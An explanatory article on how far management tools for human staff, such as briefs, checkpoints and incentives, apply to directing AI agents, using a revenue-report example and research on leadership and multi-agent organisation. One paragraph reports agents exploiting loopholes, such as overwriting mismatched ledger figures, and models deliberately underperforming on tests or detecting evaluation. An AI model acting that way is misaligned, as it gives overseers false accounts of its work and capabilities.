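# Which human management tools carry over to directing AI agents

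## What a manager's tools do and what an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and a goal and takes many steps on its own before it reports back. Agents now write software, prepare office documents and do research, and the people who direct them often say the work resembles managing junior staff. The companies that sell agents encourage the comparison. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, advises users to "think of delegating to a capable colleague".

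If the comparison holds, an experienced manager already has most of the skill needed to direct agents. A management tool here means any regular way a manager gets good work from someone else, such as a brief, a review or a promotion. Managers developed these tools for people, so whether one also works on an agent depends on how it affects a person and on what an agent is.

### What happens in a session

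Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). The model only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web, and feeds each result back to the model as more text. For example, when a user asks Claude Code to fix a program's failing tests, the agent may run the tests, read the error messages, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again. It can take dozens of such actions in a row without input from the user, who can interrupt at any point.

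A session is one conversation of this kind, however many steps it takes. During a session, the model can draw only on its training and on what is in the context window, which Anthropic's glossary describes as the session's "working memory". The window holds the user's messages, the contents of files the agent has opened, the output of commands and any standing instructions. Training gives the model a great deal of general knowledge about accounting, for example, but almost none about how a particular company keeps its accounts.

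The window is finite, and even before it fills, models recall any given piece of text in it less accurately as more is added. This effect is known as context rot. Anthropic's engineers trace it partly to the design of language models, which relate every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other. A text of n tokens has n² such pairs, and the model captures them less well as n grows. When the window nears its limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early in the session. A human colleague may also forget details of a briefing within a few days.

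The end of a session has no such parallel. The next session starts with a fresh context window and no history. Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), a notice for a developers' workshop, states, "Every time you close a session, your agent loses everything it learned." Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

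This is now only the default. A user can reopen an old session with its history, or write a context file that the agent reads at the start of every session. Claude Code also keeps notes on the user's corrections and preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of their index, whichever comes first. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a new scheduled process called dreaming, which goes through past sessions, picks out recurring mistakes and reorganises the stored notes. In each case, only text carries over. The model's training stays the same, so an agent begins each session with that training plus whatever text people or software have put in its context window.

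### Eight tools and what they need

With a human junior, eight tools do most of a manager's work.

| Tool | Its job with a human junior |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Convey intent: the purpose, the limits and what counts as finished |
| Division of work | Splits a job into parts that suit the people available |
| Checkpoints | Catch drift while it is still cheap to correct |
| Review | Catches errors before anyone relies on the work |
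| Pay and promotion | Motivate the junior to do the work well |
| Reputation | Signals to others whose work they can trust |
| Learning on the job | Builds skill, including tacit knowledge: know-how that people cannot fully write down |
| Accountability | Assigns responsibility, so that someone answers for the result |

Instructions, division of work, checkpoints and review are coordination tools. They move information between manager and worker. Pay and promotion, reputation, learning on the job and accountability are employment-based tools, because they depend on a worker who persists from one task to the next and has something to gain or lose.

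Organisation theory has a basis for this split. In *What’s “New” About New Forms of Organizing?*, Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014) argue that every organisation has to solve four problems: dividing a goal into tasks, allocating the tasks, rewarding people and informing them. Rewards secure cooperation and information secures coordination, and joint work breaks down if either fails. They assume that workers can process only so much information and that they are self-interested, so they need compensation for their effort. An agent with a finite context window fits the first assumption well, but it is much less clear whether it fits the second.

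The two groups of tools overlap in practice. Review reveals errors, but a junior who expects a review also takes more care. Instructions give workers information, but workers follow them partly because they come from the boss. Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, named three kinds of influence that supervisors have over workers. Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) lists them as formal authority (backed by the power to hire and fire), loyalty and training.

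### One request, two workers

On Monday, a finance manager at a company that sells software subscriptions writes to an analyst who joined three weeks ago: "Could you do the third-quarter revenue analysis by Thursday?"

The brief is thin, but the analyst fills in what it leaves out. Last quarter's report, on the shared drive, spreads each subscription's revenue over the months the contract covers, whereas the sales database records the whole contract on the day the customer signs. A colleague who prepares the data explains that refunds are subtracted before revenue is split by region. On Tuesday, at the coffee machine, the analyst mentions to the manager that the northern region looks oddly strong, and the manager replies that one large customer renewed early and that the report should show the renewal separately. On Wednesday the manager reads a draft and corrects two labels. On Thursday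 the report goes to the finance director with the analyst's name on the front.

The manager would probably say "I told them what I wanted and looked over the draft", but other management tools helped too. The unplanned exchange at the coffee machine served as a checkpoint, and the colleague with the refund rule was there because the department had already divided its work. Other tools depended on the analyst being an employee. The analyst is on probation and wants to make a good impression on the finance director, a motive economists call career concerns. If the total turns out to be wrong, the analyst will have to explain it, which is a good reason to recheck it on Wednesday night. Next quarter, the same analyst will need to ask about half as many questions.

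Now the manager sends the same sentence to an agent with access to the shared drive and the sales database. The agent totals the contracts by region, draws the charts, confirms that the regional figures add up and delivers a polished report the same morning. The headline figure is wrong because the agent counted each contract in full on the day of signing, and nothing in its context window contradicted that reading of "revenue".

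The agent could have followed the rule if its search had found last quarter's report. Agents such as Claude Code can also stop and ask the user a question. The early renewal is a harder case because only the manager knew about it. Next quarter, a new session may well repeat both mistakes unless someone has put the corrections where the agent will read them.

*Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) describes the same thing happening in software. A human developer would recognise that a proposed feature contradicts past decisions and stop, but an agent without that history builds the feature well, and a second agent tests and passes it.

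Managers have long written briefs that leave too much out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, borrows the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where it describes a gap in rank or experience wide enough to impede communication. The senior person overestimates what the junior knows and specifies too little, and the junior hesitates to object. The paper suggests that an agent may be just as reluctant to challenge a request, because it is biased towards following instructions and pleasing the user. Working in an office made up for the analyst's thin brief, but the agent had only the files it could search.

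### Hidden action and hidden information

Even after giving a full brief, a manager faces what economists call the principal-agent problem. It is hard to get someone to act in your interest when their aims differ from yours and you cannot see everything they do or know. "Agent" here means anyone who acts for someone else, the principal, so the analyst is the agent and the manager is the principal.

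*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) divides the problem in two. In the hidden-action case, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, and the outcome depends only partly on it, so the principal cannot work out the action from the result. The typical hidden action is effort. If the analyst reports a wrong revenue total, the manager cannot tell from the total alone whether the analyst was careless or the data was bad. In the hidden-information case, the principal may see the action but lacks something the agent knows. If the analyst leaves a small region out of the report, the manager can see the omission, but only the analyst knows whether the figures were unreliable or just tedious to collect.

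Arrow's simplest model of hidden action shows what pay is supposed to do about it. The agent chooses an action a. This leads to an outcome x, which is partly a matter of luck, though its probabilities depend on a. The principal has committed beforehand to a fee s(x), and so keeps x − s(x). The agent then picks whichever action makes this quantity largest:

E[V(s(x))] − W(a)

Here V is the value the agent places on money, E is the average over the possible outcomes, and W(a) is the burden of the action on the agent. The principal cannot choose a, but can design s so that a self-interested agent picks a good action. The fee must also be attractive enough that the agent does not work elsewhere. Monitoring can help if it gives the principal information about a beyond what x already reveals, because the fee can then depend on that information too. Arrow acknowledged that real employment looks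 little like this. Superiors judge executives on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance, and many rewards are social.

It is hard to say what V and W would stand for with an AI agent. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that financial rewards would change how an AI agent pursues its goals, and finds it unclear how a fine or a social sanction could work on one. The information problem carries over more easily. An employer knows less than a job candidate about the candidate's abilities, and may struggle afterwards to tell whether the work was good. Someone who deploys an AI agent faces both difficulties. The candidate at least knows their own abilities, but perhaps nobody knows an AI agent's. How to find out what these systems "know", and whether they report it accurately, is still an open scientific question, according to Kolt. Their actions can be easier to inspect than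 a person's, though. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a file, and a manager with enough time could read all of it.

When the revenue total is wrong, the manager also needs to know whether the failure was one of motivation, where the worker could have done the job properly but put the effort elsewhere, or of competence, where the worker tried but lacked a skill or a fact. A rough test is whether a larger stake would have changed the result. A bonus might get an analyst to recheck the figures, but not to apply a refund rule they have never heard of. The agent's mistake over signed contracts looks like a missing fact, and one of the common faults Anthropic's engineers list is prompts that falsely assume shared context.

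Not every agent failure fits that description. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents arguably have no hidden goals that they would pursue against their users' instructions. But designers can give a system an imperfect objective in training, and a system can exploit loopholes in the measure it is trained to maximise. An agent that has to make a report match the ledger might overwrite the figures that don't match, which would look a lot like shirking to the manager. The same paper cites experiments in which leading models, under controlled conditions, deliberately underperformed on tests or could tell that researchers were evaluating them. More information would not fix failures like these, but that doesn't mean a bonus would.

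Writers on directing agents disagree about how much of good management is information and how much is the employment relation. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that groups of agents face many of the same problems as human organisations, such as splitting work and catching errors, but are held together by prompts, memory, tools and permissions rather than by motivation, trust and accountability. The employment relation also involves more than pay. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, objected that economic theories built on incentives leave out authority, coordination and identification, meaning that people come to treat the organisation's aims as their own. The analyst's good report fits either view. Perhaps it was good because the analyst got the right facts in time, in which case a manager who writes those facts down can expect much the same from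 an agent. Or perhaps the analyst got those facts by asking for them, being three weeks into the job and keen to keep it.

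## The view that management skill carries over

Many people who direct agents for a living think the job is essentially to get the right facts to the agent in time, and that experienced managers already know how to do this. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, wrote that managing agents "is really a management problem" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### The case from practice

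In January 2026, Mollick described an experimental class in *Management as AI superpower*, a post on his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked students to create a startup in four days. Most were taking an executive MBA alongside a job. They included doctors and managers, and few had ever written code. They built their prototypes with two coding agents, Claude Code and Google Antigravity, and used chatbots for the market research, the pitch and the financial model. Most of the prototypes had a working core feature. Mollick, who has taught entrepreneurship for about 15 years, estimated that these students got an order of magnitude further in a couple of days than earlier classes had in a semester without AI.

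Mollick says he had no good framework to teach them, and they worked out most of it themselves. He thinks they succeeded because they could say what they wanted. This skill matters little when any decent result will do. One short prompt was enough for Claude Code to produce a complete 1980s-style adventure game, including the art, because Mollick had no particular game in mind. At work, people usually do want something specific, and each profession has its own document for describing it. Software developers write product requirements documents, film directors hand over shot lists, and the Marines issue five-paragraph orders (situation, mission, execution, administration, command). Mollick reports that these all work well as prompts because they are "attempts to get what's in one person's head into someone else's actions".

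A good delegation document, he finds, answers much the same questions in any field:

- What are we trying to accomplish, and why?
- Where does the delegated authority end?
- What counts as done?
- Which outputs does the manager need?
- Which interim outputs will show progress?
- What should the worker check before reporting back?

In a brief like this, the question about interim outputs sets up checkpoints, and the question about checks starts the review. The brief also makes delegation worthwhile more often, because it reduces failed attempts, which take up the manager's time.

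Mike Taylor (2026) goes further in *What AI Is Teaching Us About Management*. Taylor, an AI engineer who used to run a 50-person marketing agency, says agents become reliable when they get clear direction, sufficient context and well-defined tasks. He calls these techniques "identical" to those that make human teams effective. He also thinks people who spend hours refining prompts learn to brief their colleagues better. He calls this convergence "New Taylorism", after Frederick Winslow Taylor, who timed factory workers with a stopwatch in the 1880s and cut their jobs into small standard tasks. Those workers went on strike, whereas an agent will do the same task 50 times without resentment, which Mike Taylor counts as an advantage. This difference also weakens his claim that the techniques are identical, since a good part of managing people is keeping them from resenting the work.

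Software engineers give more detailed versions of the same argument. Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*, lists four skills that transfer from leading engineers to directing coding agents: scoping a task, deciding what to delegate, building in early checks and asking for regular written updates. His model brief resembles Mollick's but adds "non-goals" (work the agent should leave alone) and a list of files it must not touch. He suggests telling an agent to stop and report what is blocking it if it has made no significant progress in 15 minutes. He also borrows the management idea of limiting work in progress, because someone running too many agents will have more work to review than they can handle.

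Cate Huston (2026), in *What do managers even do now?*, is more selective about what transfers. Huston, who has written a book on engineering leadership, watched an engineer realise that running several agents in parallel had made them a manager. She saw her job as passing on the parts of management that the engineer could use right away, which did not include "how to run a 1:1". The engineer needed to think about a whole class of bugs instead of the bug at hand. In her account, managers encode their judgement in relationships, which build judgement one person at a time, and in process, which spreads it across a team. When she began to scale up her use of agents, she drew on the skills she had used to scale teams.

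These writers claim that the coordination tools carry over to agents, and the claim has some weight because Taylor and Huston have managed both people and agents and found that much the same habits worked for both. None of them suggests that pay, promotion or career prospects would get better work out of an agent.

Many executives share this general outlook. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, cite a survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG in which 76% of executives viewed agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. The survey covered 2,102 executives in 116 countries (BCG, 2025). In a newer BCG survey (2026), 47% of respondents said they spent more time managing and directing AI than doing the work themselves. These surveys measure how people think of agents and spend their time, but not how well they manage agents. "Coworker" is also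 a loose label. Ferrazzi and Smith found that people approach agents as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert, and expect to supervise each differently. They also cite an experiment in which people caught fewer errors when they believed an "AI employee" had done the work.

### An experiment with 249 leaders

The best evidence that managing people and directing AI agents draw on the same skill comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had 249 people each lead six teams of humans and six teams of AI agents.

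Every team had a leader and three followers, and worked on a "hidden profile" puzzle, a common task in research on group decisions. The team has enough information to solve it, but no single member does. In one puzzle, the team had to identify a rare fish and the virus that was making it ill, with five possible answers to each question. Every member received eight clues, four public and four private. Some clues ruled out an answer. For example, the fish has no yellow spotted scales, so it cannot be the Yellowfish. Others were irrelevant, such as one about why Greenfish migrate. Followers could talk only to the leader, by text chat and under a time limit. The leader then divided 100 percentage points among the five answers and scored higher the closer this came to the correct split, which was 50–50 if the clues left two answers equally likely.

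The AI followers ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, with instructions like those the human followers received. About half the leaders started with human teams and half with AI teams, then switched a day or two later and worked on new puzzles of equal difficulty. The researchers assigned human followers at random, so if a leader's teams kept beating expectations, the leader was probably the reason. Leaders made a large difference. Those one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one below average solved 10%.

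Leaders who did well with people also tended to do well with agents. The raw correlation between a leader's average scores in the two settings was 0.67, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers' headline figure is a "disattenuated" correlation of 0.81, which means they corrected it for measurement error. Six puzzles give only a rough estimate of anyone's skill, and the random error in each score makes the two sets of scores agree less closely than the underlying skills do. The standard correction is:

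corrected correlation = raw correlation ÷ √(reliability of human score × reliability of AI score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between leaders. The increase from 0.67 to 0.81 implies that the square root in the correction formula is about 0.83, so the scores were fairly reliable and the correction is moderate. The corrected correlation is the better guide to whether the two settings require the same skill. An employer who ran both tests on job candidates would see a correlation closer to the raw 0.67.

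Some of this agreement could come from leaders being fast typists or good at logic puzzles. The researchers had measured these "hard skills" beforehand with a typing test, an intelligence test and a solo version of the puzzle. After they controlled for hard skills, the corrected correlation was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.81) and the raw correlation was 0.52. Gender, age, ethnicity and education did not predict success with either kind of team.

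The researchers also looked at how leaders communicated. The table below shows how many standard deviations higher a leader scored for each extra standard deviation of a behaviour.

| Leader's behaviour | Human teams | AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.094 | 0.028 |
| Questions asked | 0.130 | 0.150 |
| Turns in the conversation | 0.202 | 0.175 |
| Use of "we" and "us" | 0.172 | 0.156 |
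| Positive emotion | 0.245 | 0.115 |

Good leaders of both human and AI agent teams asked more questions and had more back-and-forth, but the number of words made no clear difference. Positive emotion was the strongest predictor of success with people. With agents, the estimated association was about half as large and fell just short of statistical significance.

Skill at reading emotions in AI-generated images of faces predicted success with agents almost as well as with people (0.37 against 0.45), even though the task involved no faces. This is possibly because people who are good at reading faces are also good at working out what someone else knows. Similarly, Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found in data on 667 people that those who were better at inferring and adapting to other people's perspectives got better results with AI, but did no better when they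 worked alone.

### What the leaders did not have to do

Weidmann and colleagues wanted a cheaper way to measure how well someone leads people. The test with human followers cost $114 per participant and needed two researchers to oversee it, whereas the AI version cost $23 and ran by itself. They used agents as substitutes for human followers and took the high correlation between the two tests as evidence that the substitution works. NBER's *Leadership Skills* (2025), a summary for general readers, also presents the result as showing that success at leading agents predicts success at leading people. Because a correlation is symmetrical, supporters of Mollick's view can also use it to predict success at leading agents from success at leading people. But the agents in this study played human followers in a conversation, and managers today mostly use agents to carry out work.

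The followers' job was also very small, since they only passed on the clues they held, and the leader did the reasoning and made the decision. No follower wrote a report or a program, so no leader had to write a full brief, decide how much authority to hand over or check a finished product for mistakes. The finance manager's agent went wrong on this kind of delegated work when it spent a morning on the wrong reading of "revenue". The laboratory leaders needed to draw scattered facts out of a team, whereas a manager directing an agent often holds the missing fact, as with the customer who renewed early, and has to realise that the agent lacks it.

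The human teams were not much like employees. A leader gathered information, managed the time and made a decision, but had nobody to promote or to train for next year. Leaders had no employment-based tools with either kind of team, so the experiment can't show whether those tools matter. Some leaders still found strong human followers better to work with than AI ones, because the humans filtered information and occasionally suggested a strategy for solving the puzzle.

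A more basic problem with Mollick's class is that he compared his students only with earlier classes that had no AI, so the effect of the tools can't be separated from the effect of the students' experience. Undergraduates with the same tools and no management experience might have done almost as well. A commenter on the post pointed out that Claude Code can interview the user with multiple-choice questions and help write the delegation document. If that works well, skill at writing briefs could soon matter less than it did in the class.

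Practitioners who feel their management skill carries over are also judging their own performance. In the Weidmann experiment, the leaders keenest to lead agents tended to overrate how well they had done (a correlation of 0.29), as did those keenest to lead people (0.27).

### Management skill or knowledge of the subject

Mollick says it helped that his students had "some management and subject matter expertise" and had spent years learning to scope problems in their own fields. He writes that experts know what instructions to give, notice when something has gone wrong and are better at correcting it. His students could recognise when a financial model or a medical report was off. Recognising a faulty medical report takes medical knowledge, which a management course does not teach.

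Researchers who study human organisations have a similar argument about who should lead them. Goodall (2012), in *A Theory of Expert Leadership*, argues that organisations do better under people with a deep understanding of the core business, and that being a capable general manager "is not sufficient". In her data on US hospitals, those with a doctor as chief executive had quality scores about 25% higher than the average hospital. The most successful Formula 1 team leaders were more likely to have started as drivers, and outstanding basketball players became more successful coaches. These are mostly correlations, and the best hospitals may find it easier to attract doctors to run them. Goodall still treats management skill as one ingredient of good leadership, alongside industry experience and what she calls inherent knowledge, meaning high ability in the work itself.

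Some of her explanations for why expertise helps would apply to agents. Expert leaders set a higher standard and are better at evaluating what their staff produce. In the revenue example, a manager who knows that the company spreads each contract's revenue over the months it covers will probably see that the agent's total is too high. Without that knowledge, a manager could write a well-structured brief and still send the wrong figure to the finance director.

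Other explanations depend on having human followers. Expert leaders command respect because they have done the job, and they understand the conditions in which specialists work best. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2014) found that a boss's technical competence was the strongest predictor of employees' well-being, measured mainly by job satisfaction. That is a good reason to put experts in charge of people, but it has no obvious bearing on who should direct an AI agent.

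*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026), a laboratory study in Zurich, tried to separate the abilities that help people direct an agent. (This is Theo Weidmann, not the Ben Weidmann of the leadership experiment.) The researchers tested 100 students on computer science, essay writing and general reasoning. The students also built small web applications by instructing an agent, without seeing or editing the code. The quality of the applications had a correlation of 0.39 with computer science scores and 0.29 with writing scores. When the researchers controlled for general reasoning, the correlation for computer science fell to 0.28, and the correlation for writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. So knowing how programs work helped even students who could not see the code. But essay writing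 is only a rough measure of skill at briefing, and the study did not measure management skill itself.

Evidence from ordinary use covers far more people but separates the two abilities less cleanly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model read each transcript, inferred the user's occupation, rated their expertise at the task and judged whether the session had succeeded. "Verified success" also required hard evidence, such as passing tests. Users rated as novices reached it in 15% of sessions, and those rated intermediate or above in 28–33%. The researchers compared sessions of the same kind and similar value, so easier tasks probably don't explain the gap.

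Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, the ten largest occupational groups all had rates of verified success within seven percentage points of software professionals, and managers had the highest rate, slightly above the software group. The managers' result is the most direct support for Mollick's view outside a laboratory, and Anthropic suggests that it may reflect management skills that transfer to directing an agent. It may also be an artefact, because the user's explicit confirmation counts as evidence of success and managers may be readier than others to give it. A manager's job title is also an uncertain guide to skill. *How do you identify a good manager?* found that people who chose the manager's role did worse than people assigned to it at random.

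The result on expertise has its own weakness, because Anthropic's measure of subject knowledge may include a fair amount of management skill. The model's ratings of expertise took into account how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than it corrected them. Precise directions and well-chosen checks are much of what Mollick and Osmani mean by good delegation.

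If subject knowledge does matter, managers also need to know how much is enough. Goodall proposes that a leader should be as skilled in the core business as the top 10% of the people who do it. Anthropic's figures suggest that directing agents requires less, since most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. The knowledge is also specific to the task. On Anthropic's scale, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python is an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it mishandles at the end of the month.

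## The view that only coordination methods carry over

Mollick and the other practitioners base their advice on briefs and checks, and leave out pay and careers. Some organisation scholars and AI researchers explicitly argue for leaving them out. They say that agents pose much the same information problems as employees but have nothing like an employee's job, reputation or loyalty. A manager who accepts this keeps the coordination tools and drops the ones that depend on employment.

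### A partial analogue

Liu, a computer scientist at University College London, calls a group of AI agents a "partial organizational analogue". Such a group resembles a human organisation in five ways:

- The agents split work into roles and subtasks.
- They coordinate pieces of work that depend on one another.
- They fall into routines. Their logs show the same sequence of planning, searching, solving and checking again and again.
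- They pass work across boundaries, to other agents, to memory and tools, and to human reviewers.
- Together they produce results that no single agent's answer accounts for.

Different things hold these patterns in place among agents than among people. Liu says agents lack motivation, trust, accountability, identity, authority, socialisation, tacit knowledge and office politics, among other things. Instead they have "context architecture", which includes prompts, memory, tools, permissions, logs, fixed data formats and automatic checks. A human auditor is careful partly because the profession expects it, while a reviewer agent reviews because a prompt gives it that role and the software gives it access to the document. A committee of department heads can also make a decision acceptable to the people it affects, whereas a committee of agents produces only text, which may not reflect independent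 evidence.

Managing AI agents raises the same coordination problems as managing people, but the familiar solutions may not work. A company hierarchy saves attention because people accept their roles and answer to someone. In a hierarchy of agents, each layer of management may do little more than summarise the layer below.

### The cost of moving context

Liu builds on the economists Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson, who asked when it costs less to organise work inside a firm than to buy it on the market. They counted the costs of searching, bargaining, contracting and monitoring, and of guarding against people who take advantage. Liu replaces these with "contextual transaction cost", the cost of making the facts of a task usable on the far side of a boundary. For one event in an agent's log, such as a handoff, the formula is:

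cost = w₁τ + w₂H + w₃C + w₄D + w₅V + w₆G

The w's are weights, and the cost of a whole run is the sum over its events.

Suppose the finance manager now splits the revenue work among three agents. The first reads the northern region's contracts and reports that revenue rose 18%, or 4% without the customer who renewed early. The second condenses all the regions into one page, which includes the line "North: up 18%". The third uses that page to write next year's forecast.

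| Term | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Tokens and waiting time | The second agent reads a long report while the third waits |
| H | The handoff itself | The work changes hands twice |
| C | Compression loss | The one-page summary omits the early renewal |
| D | Semantic drift | A fact about one quarter turns into a trend |
| V | Verification burden | Someone has to go back to the contracts to check the forecast |
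| G | Governance cost | The company decides which agents may open customer contracts, and keeps records |

The second agent had one page and used it sensibly, and the third had no reason to doubt the figure. In a human team, someone might have remembered the conversation at the coffee machine. Liu argues more generally that people pass on context through shared history and informal correction, but that with agents someone has to make sure it is in the text. In this case, a handoff form with a required field for caveats would probably have been enough.

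The theory also has a rule for when to divide work at all. Extra agents are worth having if

ΔGs + ΔGp + ΔGd + ΔGv > ΔCTC + ΔK + ΔR

The left side contains the gains from specialisation, parallel work, diversity of approach and verification. The right side contains the added contextual transaction cost (CTC), computing cost (K) and governance risk (R). Neither side includes effort or pay, and the costs no longer include people taking advantage.

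### Eight thousand simulated tasks

Liu explored these ideas with a simulation of 8,000 knowledge-work tasks. Each task is a set of values on seven dimensions: complexity, ease of splitting, how far the parts depend on one another, ease of checking, ambiguity, risk, and how fast the relevant knowledge goes out of date. No agent carried out any of this work. The simulation calculated how seven ways of organising agents would do on every task, and scored them by

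collective efficiency = quality × probability of success ÷ (1 + λ × cost)

Cost includes contextual transaction cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts.

| Form | How the agents work | Success | Context costs as a share of cost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | A coordinator changes structure, checks and permissions to suit the task | 64% | 19% | 24.2 |
| Shared memory | All agents use one structured record of tasks and evidence | 59% | 34% | 20.4 |
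| Market | Agents take subtasks under structured contracts | 46% | 61% | 12.8 |
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 39% | 0% | 12.8 |
| Pipeline | Specialists work in a fixed sequence | 34% | 64% | 8.5 |
| Hierarchy | A manager agent splits the work and merges the results | 28% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Committee | Agents debate in free text | 15% | 93% | 0.1 |

The three forms that imitate human organisations, the pipeline, the hierarchy and the committee, came last. Liu argues that this is because a pipeline can carry an early error through every later stage, a hierarchy compresses the same information repeatedly, and a committee of similar agents tends to repeat one shared mistake in different words. In the simulation, the committee also cost more than 17 times as much as a single agent. The pipeline was the best choice for three of the 8,000 tasks, and the hierarchy and the committee for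 none.

Much of this ranking follows from Liu's assumptions. The model assumes that ambiguity and interdependence raise context costs, and the efficiency formula then lowers the score for those costs. The adaptive form is by definition a coordinator that takes them into account, so its win is unsurprising. The very small standard errors don't strengthen the result, since they reflect only the variation among invented tasks and would shrink further with more tasks.

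A simulation like this is still useful for working out what a theory implies. Runs with a moderate context cost were slightly more efficient (19.5) than runs with the lowest (18.2), which was not obvious beforehand. Efficiency then fell to 1.6 in the quarter of runs with the highest context cost. If the assumptions are right, some handoffs are worth their context cost. The simulation can't show whether real agents bear these costs, or in these proportions, and Liu presents it as evidence about a mechanism rather than an estimate of how agent systems perform.

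One result in the appendix counts against the idea that managers should pick a structure to suit each task. A learning algorithm that chose among all the forms except the adaptive one scored 20.33, almost the same as the 20.31 from always using shared memory. The adaptive form's lead therefore seems to come mostly from the extra abilities it has in the model, such as adjusting how much checking to do.

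### What happened with real models

Liu then ran four of the seven forms with real models on small software repairs, questions about long documents, legal reviews and literature summaries. The tests used three commercial models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) and two open models run on a local machine. All five are small and much less capable than the best models available by late 2026.

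The order changed with the commercial models. The single agent had an efficiency of 81, against 54 for the adaptive form, 45 for shared memory and 40 for the pipeline. It succeeded on every task, and shared memory raised average quality only from 92 to 94. Liu concludes that a single agent may be the most efficient organisation when tasks are small, low-risk and within a strong model's ability. However, the size of its lead depends on λ, and shared memory would rank slightly higher if cost were ignored.

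The open models did worse, and among their runs the pipeline, one of the forms that imitate human organisations, had the highest quality (76, against 69 for the single agent). Each of the three multi-agent forms succeeded in five of eight runs, one more than the single agent. Liu did not test the hierarchy or the committee with real models, so the claim that those two suit agents badly rests only on the simulation.

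### A science of managing agents

Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern and Stanford universities, are more optimistic about what human management can offer. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, they propose a field called Agent Management Science, which would study how to direct, organise, oversee and develop agents. They say that people who build agent systems now rely on intuition and trial and error, and struggle to predict the effect of adding an agent or changing the structure.

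They borrow three main concepts from research on human organisations. Bounded rationality means that workers have limited information and reasoning capacity, and must decide how to use them. Organisational information processing treats communication as necessary but demanding on resources, which is close to Liu's starting point. Organisational learning covers what workers learn from their own discoveries and from one another, including false lessons from coincidences. They also report that groupthink appears among agents, and that a prover system designed with this literature in mind more than doubled a model's success rate on hard mathematics problems.

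Proponents of this view don't expect every finding to transfer. Agents lack human incentives and motivations. Several agents often run on the same model or on close relatives of it, so they share blind spots, and a second agent's opinion is less informative than a second person's. Agents also tend to agree with what people tell them, even when it is wrong. They are reliable only on tasks shorter than those a person could handle, and they often fail to carry lessons from one task to the next, even with a memory system.

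Directing agents also has an advantage over managing people, because a manager can roll an agent back to an earlier point, replay its work or fork it into copies that try different things. After getting the wrong revenue total, the finance manager could restore the files and run the same request again with one added sentence about how the company counts revenue. Or the manager could copy the session just before the agent chose a definition and see what each choice leads to. A manager of people never finds out how the same analyst would have handled a better brief in the same circumstances. Replays of an agent vary too, because its output is partly random, so one good result proves little, but a manager can run the same request ten times.

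### What delegation between people suggests

Tomašev and colleagues also start from human organisations. The ideas they borrow include contingency theory, which holds that no structure is best everywhere, and they apply it to oversight. A company can rely on fixed checks in stable conditions, but in uncertain ones it needs people who step in when something comes up. The paper lists eleven features of a task that should affect how someone delegates it, including how easily others can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. Tomašev and colleagues suggest skipping formal delegation for tasks so short, certain and unimportant that the effort would outweigh their value.

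They also develop the idea of an authority gradient, which helped explain the finance manager's thin brief. A gradient can exist between two agents when a capable one gives a weaker one a task too hard for it. They want an agent working with people to be assertive enough to challenge an error it recognises and still accept a valid correction.

A related concept is the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a worker who accepts someone's authority will carry out without thinking critically about them. The analyst would probably reformat a chart on request but hesitate to move a sale into an earlier quarter. In today's AI systems, safety training and standing instructions set the limits of the zone, and the system complies with any request that doesn't clearly violate them. According to the paper, this is a risk in chains of delegation, because if one agent slightly misreads a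 request and passes it on, every later agent may carry out the misreading without question.

The proposed remedy is "cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should notice when a request is harmless but ambiguous, and stop to question it or ask a person to confirm. That would have helped with "revenue". But managers have to encourage this differently in agents than in people. An approachable boss hears more questions from a junior, because the junior's zone depends partly on how the boss reacts to them. An agent's zone depends on its training, which the manager doesn't control, and on its instructions. The manager can at least use the brief to name the doubts that should make the agent stop.

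The full framework goes well beyond coordination. It describes markets in which agents bid for tasks, build up public records of their reliability and put down a deposit that they lose if the work fails. According to the paper, agents would have strong incentives because a damaged reputation would reduce their future earnings. The framework therefore brings back two of the employment-based tools, though it is still an untested proposal.

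Employment-based tools also matter for the people who work alongside agents. *What effective AI leaders already know*, a November 2026 MIT Sloan article on the work of professors Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan, advises leaders to learn to manage agents as well as people. People tend to do one task at a time, but someone who directs agents has to keep many going at once. An agent takes little time to build but much longer to validate. Validation needs subject experts, and the company should reward them for their time and expertise. A company that stops trying to motivate its agents may therefore have to think harder about how to motivate the staff who check them.

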